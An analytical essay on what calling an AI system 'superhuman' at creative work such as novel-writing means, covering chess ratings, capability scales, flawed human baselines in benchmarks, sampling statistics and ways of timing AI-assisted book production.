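# Defining superhuman AI performance in creative work: speed, quality and danger

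## What "superhuman" can mean

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than a stated group of humans, by a stated measure. In the strict sense, that group is all humans. People use the word for anything from a chess program that no grandmaster can beat to a hypothetical machine that outthinks whole scientific fields, often without stating the group or the measure.

Current systems can draft a full-length novel in under an hour. A typist working at 100 words a minute needs more than 13 hours just to type 80,000 words, so these systems are superhuman, in the strict sense, at producing novel-length text quickly. But people who ask whether such a system is a superhuman novelist usually also want to know whether the book is any good, and which writers' books it is being compared with.

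### Chess, the clear case

The Elo system rates chess strength and converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score. With a win worth one point and a draw worth half, a player rated d points below the opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game. The average serious player is rated about 1500. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The best chess engines are rated about 3700. Over a hundred games against one of them, Carlsen's expected score is a little more than half a point, roughly equivalent to a single draw.

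The engine rating is approximate because engines mostly play each other, but no plausible correction would close the 900-point gap with the best human. Engines would still be superhuman in the strict sense if Fabiano Caruana or Hikaru Nakamura, who are both 12 points behind Carlsen, overtook him next month.

Even in chess, the date when machines became superhuman depends on whether the word means beating the world champion in one match or beating everyone nearly always. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Estimates put its rating near 2850, so Magnus Carlsen today could expect to score about 43 points in a hundred games against it. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that engines did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until around a decade after Deep Blue.

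Manheim's larger point is about how to tell whether a system is superhuman. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves, and their grades would have been a good measure of its strength. By the late 1990s, this method would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters like are not always the moves that win. Competition avoids this problem because two engines can play each other, and the result is valid whether or not any human understands their moves.

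Novels can't play each other as chess engines can, so readers have to compare them. Readers may disagree about which is better, and prize juries and bestseller lists often do too. Preferences can still be used to build an Elo table. In One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, business professor Ethan Mollick describes one for chatbots, in which users of a site called the Arena see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A similar table for novels would be a useful measure of what its voters like, but it would have the same problem as asking grandmasters to grade an engine's moves. People have learned to trust the engine when its move looks wrong to a grandmaster, but no final score can prove a good reader mistaken about a passage in a novel.

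### Faster, more or better

Writers on AI have proposed several ways to classify how a machine can exceed people. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* compare these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

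*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a speed superintelligence as doing whatever a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a novel that takes a person 2,000 working hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would take 12 minutes.

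Speeding up a novelist produces the same book sooner, with no better dialogue. Bostrom's definition also refers to a typical mind, which may be unable to write a publishable novel at any speed. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) makes the point more generally and distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that would be different in nature. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A program that drafts a novel in under an hour meets the "much faster" half of Bostrom's definition, but separate evidence is needed to show that it can do what a human can do.

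Collective superintelligence, as Leo and Pablo describe it in *Collective superintelligence*, is a large set of smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing system. This form suits AI because software is easy to copy. A thousand copies of a novel-writing system can write a thousand novels in the time one copy takes to write one, but they can't as easily finish a single novel a thousand times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective has to split the job into parts that can run in parallel, and that communication between the parts adds overhead. In a novel, the final chapter depends on what happened in the third. Copies can draft chapters in parallel from an agreed outline, but someone still has to make the chapters consistent.

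Increasing creative output may also fail to produce a proportional increase in great work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* said that the world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers as in the age of Mozart and Beethoven, yet nobody speaks of 1,000 Mozarts. The commenter blamed limited attention, since a field can notice and absorb only so much work. Others replied that early workers took the easy discoveries, or that later generations fail to recognise the geniuses among them. The data they were discussing were mostly counts of inventions and advances, which are consistent with all three explanations. If the attention explanation is even partly right, a machine could add a million competent novels without much changing the number that become celebrated.

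Quality superintelligence is the form of superintelligence closest to what people mean by a great writer. Pablo and Leo define it in *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* emphasizes tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all, and the notes add that such a system need not be better at the things humans already do. A quality superintelligence could therefore be an ordinary novelist. To be superhuman at fiction in this sense, it would have to write books that no person could write, and readers would have to be able to notice the difference.

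### Ladders and percentiles

Bostrom's forms describe directions in which a system can improve, but not how far it has progressed in any of them. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, provides one scale for this, based on relative ability and illustrated mostly with board games. The last column below applies the scale to fiction.

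| Rung | Meaning | Example in Arbital | A novel at this rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its human operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master | Contains nothing its operators could not have written |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master | A poor book with a few good lines |
| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | A home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | Readers choose it about half the time |
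| High-human | Matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 | Stands beside the work of very good novelists |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 | Readers choose it every time |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess around 2016 | No editor's note improves it |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above the human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017 | Moves readers by means no writer can explain |
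| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers in 2007 | No better novel could exist |

The lower half of the scale transfers well enough to creative work. In the upper half, "always wins" assumes an agreed way to pick a winner, and "optimal" probably has no meaning for a novel. The most useful level for creative work may be "efficient", because it can be tested by having a good editor revise the machine's draft and checking whether readers prefer the edited version. If they do, the system is not efficient, regardless of its speed.

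Arbital's levels also don't form a strict order. Optimal play at tic-tac-toe is not superhuman, because anyone can learn to play perfectly. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it shocks the masters while still making errors they can see. An example would be a novel with astonishing prose and a continuity error, such as a heroine whose eyes change colour. Speed and skill can also be at different levels. Arbital illustrates a very high ceiling with an arithmetic race, in which a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. Drafting speed has a high ceiling too, so a system may rank near the top for speed and near the middle for craft.

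The ladder measures a system against its programmers or operators, who may never have written fiction. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), compares systems with a wider group and grades them by percentile. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally called "Virtuoso") reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Deep Blue rates only as Exceptional, while Stockfish, a modern chess engine, rates as Superhuman.

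The rating then depends on who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues suggest adults who are literate and fluent in English. If 100 out of 100,000 such adults can write a publishable novel, a system that writes slightly worse than the weakest of those 100 still beats 99.9% of the whole group and rates as Exceptional. Measured against the 100 novelists alone, the same system comes last and doesn't even rate as Competent.

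Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert at illustration because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But their own rule calculates percentiles among people who have the skill, and most people cannot draw, so beating the general public is little evidence that the system reaches the 90th percentile of illustrators. They did not rate it Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and garbled lettering. They also note that users who could not write good prompts got weaker pictures than the system could produce.

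*From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard rises over time. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the work.

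The definition lets the humans use their best individual or a group of whatever size works best, even ten thousand authors for one novel. The machine must produce better work and be at least ten times faster. By this standard, a system that wrote a competent thriller in an hour would fall far short, but one that took eleven months to write a novel could qualify if the novel was better than anything humanity could produce in a decade.

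At the other end, Mollick uses "superhuman" to mean better than most humans, or even most experts. By that definition, GPT-4 was already superhuman at some tasks. In one study Mollick cites, it helped people rethink a difficult emotional situation better than 85% of human advisers did. One of Mollick's tiers is for systems that beat the average expert at a clearly defined task but not the best people, and One Useful Thing places aspects of writing there. This is a reasonable measure, and may be the most relevant one for somebody choosing between a machine and whichever professional is available, but it is a much lower standard than the one Stockfish meets.

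Loose comparisons between programs and humans have been unreliable in language research. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of language understanding on which programs had beaten the "human baseline". On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks, the leading systems beat the humans on six. But the humans were mostly crowdworkers, paid as little as $3.60 an hour on one task, and on another they answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the number given to the programs. This baseline was a weaker standard than the one chess programs met by beating Kasparov.

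### Strength and effort

Even if everyone agrees on which humans to compare a system with and on who did better, the word "superhuman" still reduces at least two quantities to a yes or no. One is strength, or how good the result is compared with human results. The other is effort, or the resources the system used to produce it.

An AI system can beat people on strength, meaning how well it performs, while doing far worse on effort, meaning the resources it uses. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are mostly easy for people. The average paid online worker gets about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, generating about 57 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per puzzle. This cost about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

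The imbalance may well run the other way with novels. A draft that costs a few dollars and reads a little worse than a professional's is weak on strength but extraordinary on effort. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) raises the same difficulty with hairdressers: if machines replaced all of them by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, would the machines be human-level? If not, machines could take over an entire trade without reaching human level. If so, it is hard to say how bad a haircut can get before it stops counting. AI Impacts separates matching humans at any cost from matching them at human cost, and holds that each matters for different questions. The first bears on what a system might be capable of, and the second on who still has work.

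Besides strength and effort, some skills have dimensions of their own. In persuasion, shifting a weakly held opinion is much easier than persuading someone to enter a religious order. In fiction, a system might excel at short stories but fail to keep a 300-page novel coherent, or write romance well but comedy badly.

Using "superhuman" loosely is defensible when the answer is obvious under any definition. People often use the word for an imagined case of this kind, such as a machine that writes better novels than anyone alive, in seconds, for pennies. They can discuss what that machine would do to publishing without fixing a percentile, and insisting on one can divert the discussion into details on which everyone has different expectations. Loose usage also works for chess. It is much harder to defend in a claim about an existing system that is very fast, fairly cheap and of disputed quality,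 because whether that system counts as superhuman depends on the definition.

### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who calls a machine a superhuman novelist has chosen a task, a comparison group, a time limit, a judge and a cost limit, even if they don't state these choices.

The task might be turning a one-page outline into a finished manuscript, or it might include coming up with an idea worth a novel. The comparison group is the humans whose performance sets the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard for general intelligence. That standard is sensible for breadth of ability but very low for fiction, since most well-educated adults have never finished writing a novel.

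Few of these schemes consider speed. Bostrom's first form is defined entirely by speed, and Genewein and colleagues require a tenfold speed advantage, but the percentile levels have no time limit, so a system that took ten years to write each book could still count as superhuman on them. Measuring speed also requires deciding when to start and stop timing. Timing only the program's draft leaves out the month a person might spend repairing it.

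The rules of chess determine who wins, but a novel needs a judge. That could be a panel of editors, paying customers or readers who do not know which book a machine wrote, and each may pick a different winner. A definition also has to settle whether being human counts. The surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes ask about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and tell respondents to ignore aspects where being human is an advantage in itself, such as eligibility for a jury. Some readers want a novel to come from a person who has lived through something. If a definition treats that wish as part of a book's quality, a machine may lose a comparison it would otherwise win.

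Cost is the easiest of the five to forget, because demonstrations rarely include it. The survey definition includes cost, so a machine that writes better novels than any human, but at ten million dollars each, does not meet it.

Once the blanks are filled in, the stranger's question splits into claims that people can check. One, which is true, is that the system turns a one-page brief into 80,000 readable words faster than any human can. Another, which timing the system can't settle, is that experienced readers who don't know who wrote what prefer its novels to those of the best living novelists, at no more than a novelist's usual fee.

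## Choosing the task and the humans to compare with

In a fair test, an AI writer and the people it is compared with do the same task. This is harder to arrange for a novel than for a chess game, because the rules of chess define the task, while two writers told to "write a novel" may do very different work.

If the task is to write 80,000 words of prose, a word counter can check the result, but a program that prints the word "rain" 80,000 times would pass. So would a readable draft whose plot stops making sense halfway through. If the task is to write a novel an editor would accept, the writer also has to find a premise, plan, reread, cut and revise. The choice of editor matters because a literary imprint and a romance publisher want different books, and either may turn down a good one because it recently bought something similar.

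Cost comparisons can easily mix up these two tasks. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitate award-winning authors, and gave language models the same assignment. The researchers estimate that such a writer would earn $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, while training a model on one author's books and generating that many words costs a median of $81. However, the $81 covers only raw text, not the publishable prose a writer would deliver for $25,000. The researchers acknowledge this, and did not estimate the cost of turning the raw text into a book.

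### What the brief has to fix

A usable brief might ask for a crime novel of 70,000 to 90,000 words for adult crime readers, based on the writer's own premise. Both sides may use reference books and the internet, but the human writers may not use AI and no human may help the machine. Each side delivers one manuscript and revises it only twice, in response to notes from the same editor.

Changing any of these terms can change the winner. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for excerpts of up to 450 words, partly because the models they tested could not keep a long narrative coherent. That limit was reasonable for studying style, but it left out what was then the models' weakest skill.

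Novelists routinely revise their work, while a model that runs once does not, and comparisons can easily overlook this difference. In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a plain prompt and did not refine it, because they considered careful prompting a form of collaboration. This excluded human help but also left the model no chance to revise. Best-of-n selection, where an operator generates twenty novels and submits the best, creates the opposite problem. Few novelists have twenty finished manuscripts to choose from, and if a person chooses the best one, the model has received human help.

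Reading material counts as a tool too. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers received 20 excerpts from the author they were to imitate, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. Prompted models received the same material, and readers with creative-writing training mostly rejected the models' text. But those readers preferred text from models trained on the author's complete works, far more material than the writers were given. Some of the writers may have been reading that author for years, though, so it is hard to say who had the advantage.

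Who supplies the idea can matter as much as the tools. Marco and colleagues had GPT-4 and Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist, invent 30 film titles each, then had each write a synopsis of about 600 words for every title, 60 in all. Critics strongly preferred Pron's work, but they rated the style of GPT-4's synopses 57% more original, on average, when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own. Pron did about as well with either set, and slightly better on some measures with GPT-4's titles. He disliked those titles and tried to take them in a different direction.

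A detailed outline gives a model much more of the story than a title does. Marco and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 summarised published stories and language models wrote new ones from the summaries. Those models started with plots that a professional had already turned into a working story. A test of whether a machine can replace a novelist should require it to supply its own premise, but the brief can include an outline if the claim is only that the machine can ghostwrite.

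Even a careful brief produces only one book. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) treats a task as a set of instances that vary along several dimensions, and asks what we should make of a chess system that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. For novels, five genres, three lengths and four readerships would give 60 kinds to test.

Averages can hide this kind of unevenness. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test based on programming contests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants. It produced outstanding solutions about as often as people with similar ratings, on 5% of problems compared with their 4%. But it reached a solid standard on only 32.5% of problems, compared with their 56.2%.

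### How language researchers measured people

Around 2020, programs appeared to overtake people on tests of language understanding, but the human baselines, the scores the programs had to beat, were not all calculated the same way. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues examined how researchers had produced them. For one SuperGLUE task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% was an average over four sets of answers. For another, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, five people answered each question and the majority answer counted, which gave 93.6%. Voting cancels out many individual mistakes, so the second score, unlike the first, measures how well a group does rather than a typical person.

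SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, had a different flaw. Its creators measured human performance by marking one worker's answer to each question against other workers' answers. This probably made people look worse than they were, since two careful readers can highlight slightly different phrases. The creators also paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions every two minutes.

Some of the official answers were wrong. The answer key for one SuperGLUE question listed "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A program trained on similar questions can learn a dataset's quirks, but a careful person has no way to guess them. When researchers asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen six of the word-meaning questions, only 11 agreed with the official answer that "line" means the same thing in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line".

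Tedeschi and colleagues recommended training people properly, paying them better and reporting who they were and how they were recruited. They also wanted researchers to publish each person's answers, so that others could work out the best and worst individual scores as well as the average. They thought the evidence was too poor to support a claim that either AI systems or people were ahead.

Some of this advice has since been written into published standards, but practice is well behind. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a human performance level among its 46 criteria for a good AI benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers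 that introduced question-answering tests about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people.

They then measured how much such details matter. When people glimpsed an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% of answers right, and 13 of 20 AI models beat them. With the same images, questions and models, but with the question shown first and unlimited viewing time, people got 81% right and only six models beat them. A weekend deadline or a low fee could plausibly lower a novelist's score by as much.

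### Which humans

Imagine a system whose novels blind readers prefer to those of 85% of working novelists. Whether it is superhuman depends on the comparison group.

AI easily outperforms average adults in creative work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that on many AI benchmarks, "superhuman" means only that a model has exceeded average human accuracy. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions with the same tools. This is sensible for memory or reasoning, which everyone uses daily. It is also a fair standard for a wedding speech, but almost no standard at all for a novel.

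Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers mostly test whoever is easy to get, such as students, collaborators and online workers. They want scales based on the world's population, on which the share of people who can do a task shrinks by the same factor at each level. If that factor is ten, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. It would be useful to know where writing a publishable novel falls on such a scale, but they calibrate theirs with questions that have right answers.

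Working professionals are the natural comparison group for questions about jobs or what readers will buy, and the imagined system beats most of them. But "professional" could mean someone who lives from their writing, has a publishing contract or has a relevant degree. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose writers from top degree programmes and describe them both as representative of expert writers and as an emerging literary elite, which are different standards. All of them lived in the United States, because the university could not easily pay people without US tax numbers. They were also imitating famous authors, and a good novelist may be much better at writing in a distinctive style of their own than at imitation.

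Marco and colleagues chose Pron in the spirit of chess matches against the best player alive. The imagined system fails against writers of this rank. The best opponent suits a test of the strict claim that a machine beats every human, because one clear loss refutes it. A win over Pron would have proved much less, because every other great novelist would have remained untested. The result is also little evidence about employment, since most working novelists are not the best alive.

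A team is a different standard of comparison from a single writer, and published novels are partly the work of teams, because editors, copy editors and early readers have worked on them. Evaluators should therefore compare a machine's raw draft with a novelist's raw draft, or put both through the same editing.

How human teams are scored can decide whether they beat the machine, as Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* found with a 2025 mathematics competition. Eight teams of strong students and specialists had four and a half hours for 23 hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22% of them and the average team solved 19%, a difference of less than one problem. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. That combined score gave the humans eight attempts to the machine's one, and Epoch AI thought the fairest figure lay between 19% and 35%. The choice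 matters less now, since models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped*. Pooling results this way is harder with novels, because somebody has to pick the best of the eight manuscripts.

The hardest group to beat may be professionals who use AI, because their work improves whenever the AI does. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists faults that writers have found in AI text, including repetition, clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings. A skilled novelist can fix most of these, so a novelist working with the system should usually beat the system alone. If that stops being true, the novelist is no longer improving the book, and the system has reached the level Arbital calls "efficient". Professionals who use AI may also be the most realistic comparison for a publisher in 2026, since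 the novelists it hires can use the same tools.

### How many professionals a machine has to beat

Even with the group settled, nobody can test all of it. Suppose a fraction q of professionals are better than the machine, and organisers choose n professionals at random. The chance that none of the better ones is in the sample is (1 − q)^n. If the machine beats everyone in the sample, the largest q still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

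q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 straight wins, q is 9.5%, so a machine that has beaten all 30 randomly chosen novelists could still be worse than nearly one novelist in ten. One loss among the 30 would raise q to about 15%.

| Straight wins against randomly chosen professionals | Share who could still be better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A machine must win about 2,995 comparisons in a row to rule out the possibility that more than one professional in a thousand is better. Even this falls well short of the strict sense of "superhuman". If exactly one of 10,000 professional novelists is better than the machine, a random sample needs 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including that person.

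The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that the results are independent, and that a better writer always wins. The last assumption favors the machine. If a better novelist wins only 60% of comparisons with it, because readers differ and writers have off days, then 30 straight wins are compatible with almost 16% of professionals being better. The calculation also assumes that the machine stays the same throughout and that the writers try as hard as they would for their own books.

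*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions, had too few people and too few questions. Nine practitioners answered 40 questions, and the best got 67.5% right. Seven of 29 language models scored higher, but none by a statistically significant margin. Even if a model had clearly beaten all nine, 28% of practitioners could still have been better than it, assuming the nine were a random sample.

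Random sampling works worst for the people who matter most to the strict claim, the very best novelists, because they are so rare that most samples miss them. Those who are invited may also refuse, since they have contracts and reputations to protect and few will be tempted by $75 for an excerpt. If they all refuse, 2,995 wins against everyone else would not show how the AI compares with them. Pron agreed more readily than the researchers had expected, but he was already curious about machine writing, and such curiosity is not a sound basis for selecting the world's best novelist.

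Chess avoids this problem because its rating list identifies the best players. Fiction has no such list, and a great writer's reputation may rest on two books out of fifteen, so a commissioned piece probably won't match that writer's best work. For a strict claim, it is better to invite a few dozen writers whom critics and readers independently rank near the top than to add another thousand at random. The invited group can't be used to estimate a percentage like those in the table, but it is much more likely to include someone who can beat the machine.

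### Whether humans are the right yardstick

Some researchers would rather stop measuring AI against humans. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists who can't see the limits of their own abilities. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who as a species are bad at it. Building tests around human performance may lead researchers to aim too low and ignore useful tasks that no person can do.

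Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach, though they leave open what counts as useful. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. The definition still requires choosing a comparison group, because "exceed humans" has to mean exceeding some humans in particular. The objection is strongest where the answer is a physical fact, such as the shape of a protein, and weaker for fiction, where a book's quality depends largely on what human readers think of it.

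Speed of adaptation might still be a useful measure for fiction. The nearest working example is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. It scores a system's adaptation against people's, based on how many moves a player needs on first meeting each game. If people need h moves to finish a level and the system needs a larger number a, the system scores (h/a)². *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system taking twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore gets only a quarter of the credit.

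For novels, organisers could count rounds of editing instead of moves. If established novelists need three rounds of notes before an editor accepts their first book in an unfamiliar genre, and the system needs six, it scores 25%. It is hard to find a genre unfamiliar to a model trained on a vast amount of published writing. Organisers could invent a literary form with its own rules and show the novelists and the system ten examples, but they might then be measuring a talent for invented forms. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same objection to the ARC puzzles, which may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

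The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on individual authors are an example of adaptation in fiction. The researchers found no link between how much of an author's work a model had trained on and how often readers preferred its text. They reported the cost of training but not how long it took, so we can't calculate how quickly the models adapted. A fair comparison of speed would also require deciding when the human writers' learning began, since they had read fiction for most of their lives before they saw the 20 excerpts.

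Adaptation speed could help a publisher decide which system to train for a new series. It is much less useful for choosing between two finished manuscripts, because a novelist who took twenty years to learn to write one superb book would score terribly on speed.

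## Measuring how fast the work is done

Speed is much easier to measure than quality, because people can agree on how long a program took to produce a manuscript even if they may never agree on how good it is. Speed also matters more to some buyers, since a newspaper that needs a drawing by six o'clock can't use a better one that arrives the next morning. Fast enough production also makes new kinds of commissions worthwhile. A parent who is unlikely to pay a novelist to write a book for one child's birthday might pay for an hour of computing to produce one.

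The best-known evidence that speed can win in a real market comes from a romance author who goes by the name Coral Hart.

### The 45-minute novel

Most of what is known about Hart's output comes from one New York Times article, Alexandra Alter's "The New Fabio Is Claude", from February 8, 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*, Hart produced more than 200 romance novels in 2025 using AI models such as Anthropic's Claude. During a Zoom interview with the Times, one of Hart's programs generated a complete novel in the background, about a rancher and a city girl, in about 45 minutes. Hart compared generating a book in a day with taking six months to write one, and asked "who's going to win the race?"

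Retellings have exaggerated this speed. The title of Newser's *With AI, Romance Novelist's Books Are Done in 45 Minutes* (2026) presents a single run as the usual pace. Hart's own "day" is much longer than 45 minutes, and 200 books a year averages one every 1.8 days.

The 45-minute run happened during a call with a reporter, but the figures of 200 books, roughly 50,000 sales and a six-figure income come from Hart herself. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* complained that the Times made little effort to confirm such claims, and pointed out that Hart sells courses on writing novels with AI. Outsiders can't easily count the books because Hart keeps her current pen names secret.

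If the figures are right, the average book sold 250 copies. At $100,000, the lowest six-figure income, each book would have earned $500. A novelist who spent 1,000 hours on a book that earned $500 would make 50 cents an hour. Hart runs the AI pen names alone, according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*, and wanted to see if publishing more books could replace paying for advertising. If she worked 2,000 hours that year, all on these books, she spent ten hours on each and earned $50 an hour before costs. Working that fast let her make a living from books that each earned too little to justify a novelist's time, without readers having to prefer them to other people's.

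Readers may not have liked Hart's books much. Aftermath reports that most of those on Goodreads, a reader review site, have one or two stars. In PublishDrive's podcast *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*, Hart said that the pen name in the Times article was part of an experiment in how readers respond to minimal editing. She had written 90 books before using AI, and described its output as a rough start that she shapes and edits. Her sales are therefore better evidence of what an experienced romance author can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

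Other authors may lose sales even if their books are better. Marie Force, a best-selling romance novelist, worries that the flood of AI books makes newer authors harder to discover (Landymore, *“Novelist” Boasts That Using AI She Can Churn Out a New Book*, quoting the Times).

### Four ways to time a novel

"How fast is it?" can refer to at least four quantities, and Hart's case supplies a rough figure for each.

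| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers | Hart's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw generation speed | Output while the program runs | How long does a draft take to generate? | One draft in about 45 minutes |
| Elapsed time | From receiving the brief to delivering the accepted work | When can the buyer have it? | About a day, by her account |
| Hands-on time | Human labour, including prompting, selecting and revising | How much work is left for people? | At most 10 hours, in a 2,000-hour year |
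| Throughput | Finished works in a period, counting all copies of the system | How many books can go on sale? | Over 200 a year |

Throughput and drafting speed can improve by very different amounts. Before AI, Hart wrote up to a dozen books a year, according to Newser, so her throughput rose about 17-fold. If those dozen books filled 2,000 working hours, each took about 167 hours, and a 45-minute draft is over 200 times faster. Work that the program doesn't do, such as planning, checking and publishing, probably explains much of the gap.

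AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes an automated loop that drafted each chapter of a detective novel, criticised it, rewrote it and went on to the next, for about $20 a book. The post presents the choice of genre as the only human decision, but it also describes a weekend of set-up, using a workflow borrowed from a friend, and several rounds of repairs. The early chapters had confused points of view, the second book's outline was too much like the first's, and two covers showed the same pair of characters in the same pose.

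The author then scheduled the books three weeks apart, because daily releases would have made the automation too obvious. Generating the text took a night, but getting all three books on sale would take at least six weeks, which is the time that matters to a publisher with a spring list to fill.

It also matters whether the timing includes building the system. The programmer Scott French wrote *Just This Once*, a romance in the style of Jacqueline Susann published in 1993, with a program he had reportedly spent eight years developing. If all eight years count towards that one book, the machine was slower than nearly any human novelist. A modern chatbot's development time is spread over so many users that each book's share is tiny, so it is reasonable to leave it out. If a publisher builds a special system for a single series, each book's share is much larger, as it was for French.

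### How long people take

Calculating how many times faster a machine is than a person requires timing people too, and the available figures are rough. For example, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated how long people spend on a page or a picture to assign it a share of a person's yearly emissions.

One comparison assumed that people write 300 words an hour, or a 250-word page in 50 minutes. ChatGPT wrote 292 words in 4.4 seconds when timed, or a page in about 3.8 seconds, which is nearly 800 times faster. At that rate it could have produced 80,000 words in 20 minutes, though models of the time could not keep a long story coherent.

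The figure of 300 words an hour comes from a magazine article that gave it as Mark Twain's output and called it representative of authors, which is thin evidence for an average. A writer who drafts 1,000 words an hour needs 80 hours for an 80,000-word novel, while one at Twain's pace needs 267, so the choice of writer can change the ratio more than threefold. Anyone collecting better figures today would also need to ask writers whether they use AI. In a BookBub survey of more than 1,200 authors, cited by The Decoder, about a third used it for plotting, outlining or writing.

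Tomlinson and colleagues left out revision because both human and AI text need it. But adding equal hours to both sides shrinks the ratio, even though the difference in hours stays the same. If the 80,000-word novel needs 100 hours of revision whoever drafts it, the human total is 367 hours and the AI total is a little over 100. The AI is then less than four times as fast, rather than nearly 800 times.

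Their estimate of 3.2 hours for an illustration comes from dividing an average project price of $200 by an average hourly rate of $62.50, not from timing illustrators. Both figures are from Thumbtack, a website for hiring professionals. If illustrators doubled their project prices but kept the same hourly rate, the estimate would double to 6.4 hours even if they worked at the same speed. The price might also cover corrections, emails with the client or the right to print the picture.

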